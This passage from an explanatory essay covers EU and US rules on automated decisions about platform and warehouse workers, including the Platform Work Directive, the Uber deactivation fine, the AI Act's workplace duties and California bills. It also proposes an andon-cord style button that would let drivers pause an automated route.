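The directive strengthens an older rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they affect people significantly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking that regulation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). After complaints from 171 French drivers, the authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 and found that the company's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. Uber plans to appeal. It called the fine disproportionate and said that people now take part in such decisions and drivers can complain, as InternetUA's *У Нідерландах Uber оштрафували на €825 мільйонів за порушення прав водіїв* (2026) reports.

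Some of the drivers had been suspected of fraud, such as lengthening a trip on purpose to earn more. A driver who detours around a closed bridge can leave the same location record as one who is cheating. A human reviewer who has only that record cannot distinguish the two any better than the software can. The reviewer learns about the bridge by asking the driver or reading the driver's complaint.

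The directive requires platforms to name a contact person with whom workers can discuss the facts and circumstances behind a decision. But this discussion takes place after the decision, when the driver may already have lost several days' income. Simet and Bacciarelli report a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, but they suggest that reviewers often learn something that changes the outcome.

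A reviewer may also approve whatever the software recommends without scrutiny. In the San Francisco dismissal, people at Andon Labs reviewed the agent's recommendation, but they had also prompted it. The directive requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, which should make such approval harder. To check whether it does, a regulator would have to find out how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

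### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the rules. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

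An EU directive binds governments, so a courier in Germany generally cannot enforce it against a private company until Germany passes its own law. Until their countries act, the about 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms must rely on existing national law and the data protection rules used against Uber. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blower protection late.

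### The AI Act in the workplace

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms, but its strict rules for "high-risk" systems cover only some of their software. *Recital 57* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the workplace uses that count as high-risk. They include decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal, the monitoring and evaluation of staff, and the allocation of tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits.

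A program that orders milk is not on this list. A program that assigns routes by address and van size probably isn't either, but one that gives the hardest routes to the drivers with the best records would be. The law firm Lewis Silkin considers shift scheduling a doubtful case. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), summarises draft European Commission guidelines under which routine tools with little impact can fall outside the rules, unless their output materially affects workers' rights or prospects. The Act classifies systems by their effects on people, so an agent could misunderstand the kitchens it supplies without being classed as high-risk.

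For systems that do count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what employers must do:

- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- suspend it if they have reason to think it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

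The last duty resembles the cord, except that it falls on the employer. Under this article, a worker can report the danger but has no power to suspend anything.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Lawyers may dispute whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant design change.

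Another part of the Act, the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions by high-risk systems. The amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk but not this right, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that employers in Spain and Portugal must already give staff representatives information about the algorithms they use, and that collective agreements can add further rules. The amendments softened a duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

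### Bills in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law, so most of the activity is in the states. In 2021 California passed AB 701, which requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that leave no time for meals or the toilet. A worker who thinks a quota breaks this rule can ask for a description of the quota and 90 days of data on her speed. New York, Washington and Minnesota later passed similar laws. A packer could use the data to show that her speed falls whenever a certain aisle is blocked, but the law does not require the warehouse to ask her about the aisle when setting the quota.

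California's legislature went further in 2025 with SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have required employers to notify workers in writing before using automated systems for decisions about their jobs, and would have barred employers from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that the notice requirement would cover even harmless tools, and pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency.

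Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs and pay, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those rules. They must explain the technology to people beforehand and, with several exceptions, let them opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. A decision can fall outside them if a manager reads the agent's recommendation, considers other information and has the power to reject the recommendation. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new version, SB 947, in early 2026.

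### Getting knowledge in before the system acts

The cord and the legal rights do different jobs.

| | Andon cord | Review under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker must show | Nothing beyond a suspicion | Which decision she disputes |
| Who responds | A team leader who knows the job | A contact person at the platform |
| Time to respond | Usually under a minute | Up to two weeks |
| What happens meanwhile | The line stops if nobody solves the problem | The decision can stay in force |
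| What it protects | The car, and every later car with the same fault | The worker's income and rights |

A suspended driver needs a way to contest the decision, since the power to halt an operation would not help her. But a two-week review would come too late for a courier who can see that tonight's route crosses a flooded underpass.

A few of the directive's provisions could bring local knowledge into a system earlier. Before a platform processes workers' data with an automated system, it must assess the risks to them and seek their and their representatives' views as part of that assessment. This applies to freelancers too. The platform must also consult representatives early, and they can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. Where employees have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them.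 Representatives have no veto, so a platform can listen to their objections and proceed anyway, as Louisville's officials did.

Consultation suits stable facts that many workers know, such as how long it takes to climb the stairs in a district of old flats. Riders could tell their representative that the app allows two minutes for the climb and that five would be realistic. Consultation is too slow for short-notice changes, such as a street market announced the night before.

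Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another, and may not monitor it. Riders are likely to use it to warn each other about broken lifts and bad junctions. Because of the ban on monitoring, these warnings reach the system only if someone passes them on. The ban still seems justified, since riders would say less in a chat that their manager could read.

The closest European law comes to letting workers stop a system's decisions is a 1989 directive on safety at work, which bars employers from punishing employees who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The Platform Work Directive keeps this right and requires platforms to provide reporting channels to protect their employees' safety. But the 1989 right does not cover problems that endanger nobody, such as a closed loading bay or a kitchen without a stove, and it does not extend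 to freelancers.

A company could build the equivalent of a cord into its app. A driver would press a button to hold one stop on the route while the rest went ahead. A dispatcher would have until the van reached the last convenient turning to reply, and if nobody did, the van would skip the stop. The hold would not count against the driver's rating, and the reason, once known, would go into the record for that address. None of the laws described here requires such a button. It would need a trial, because an agent that misread the reason could put a new error into its records.

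### What employers object to

The most obvious objection to giving workers this power is cost. Toyota has a team leader for every few workers, but a delivery company with one dispatcher for thirty loading bays cannot respond within half a minute. Smaller firms also have fewer people to write notices and reviews. Supporters of the cord reply that it saves money by catching faults early, but this depends on someone removing the causes. A plant that only resets the alarm will soon have to pay for another stop. Employers can limit the cost by keeping the pause small, as Toyota does when it stops one section of the line and keeps the next one running.

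Employers also worry about delay, because software companies change their products constantly and consultation on every change would be slow. The directive requires consultation only on new systems and substantial changes, although platforms must tell workers about any change that affects their working conditions. Delay is a more serious concern when safety is at stake, since a platform may need to suspend a driver accused of assault immediately. The directive allows this as long as a person makes the decision, which can be done in minutes, and the review comes afterwards.

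The best-supported objection is that people might misuse this power. Workers could pull a cord to get a rest, and drivers could dispute every bad rating. Even honest people are often wrong, as the car-parts merchants were when they overrode the stocking program. But a worker who pulls the cord escalates the problem to someone else rather than deciding how to build the car, and the team leader can restart the line. A mistaken pull therefore causes only a short pause, whereas a mistaken override stays in force until somebody notices.

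A company can also check its records to see whether held deliveries would have failed more often than similar ones that went ahead. It would learn more by checking a whole depot than by ranking individual drivers, who would probably stop pressing the button if they thought the count might be used against them.
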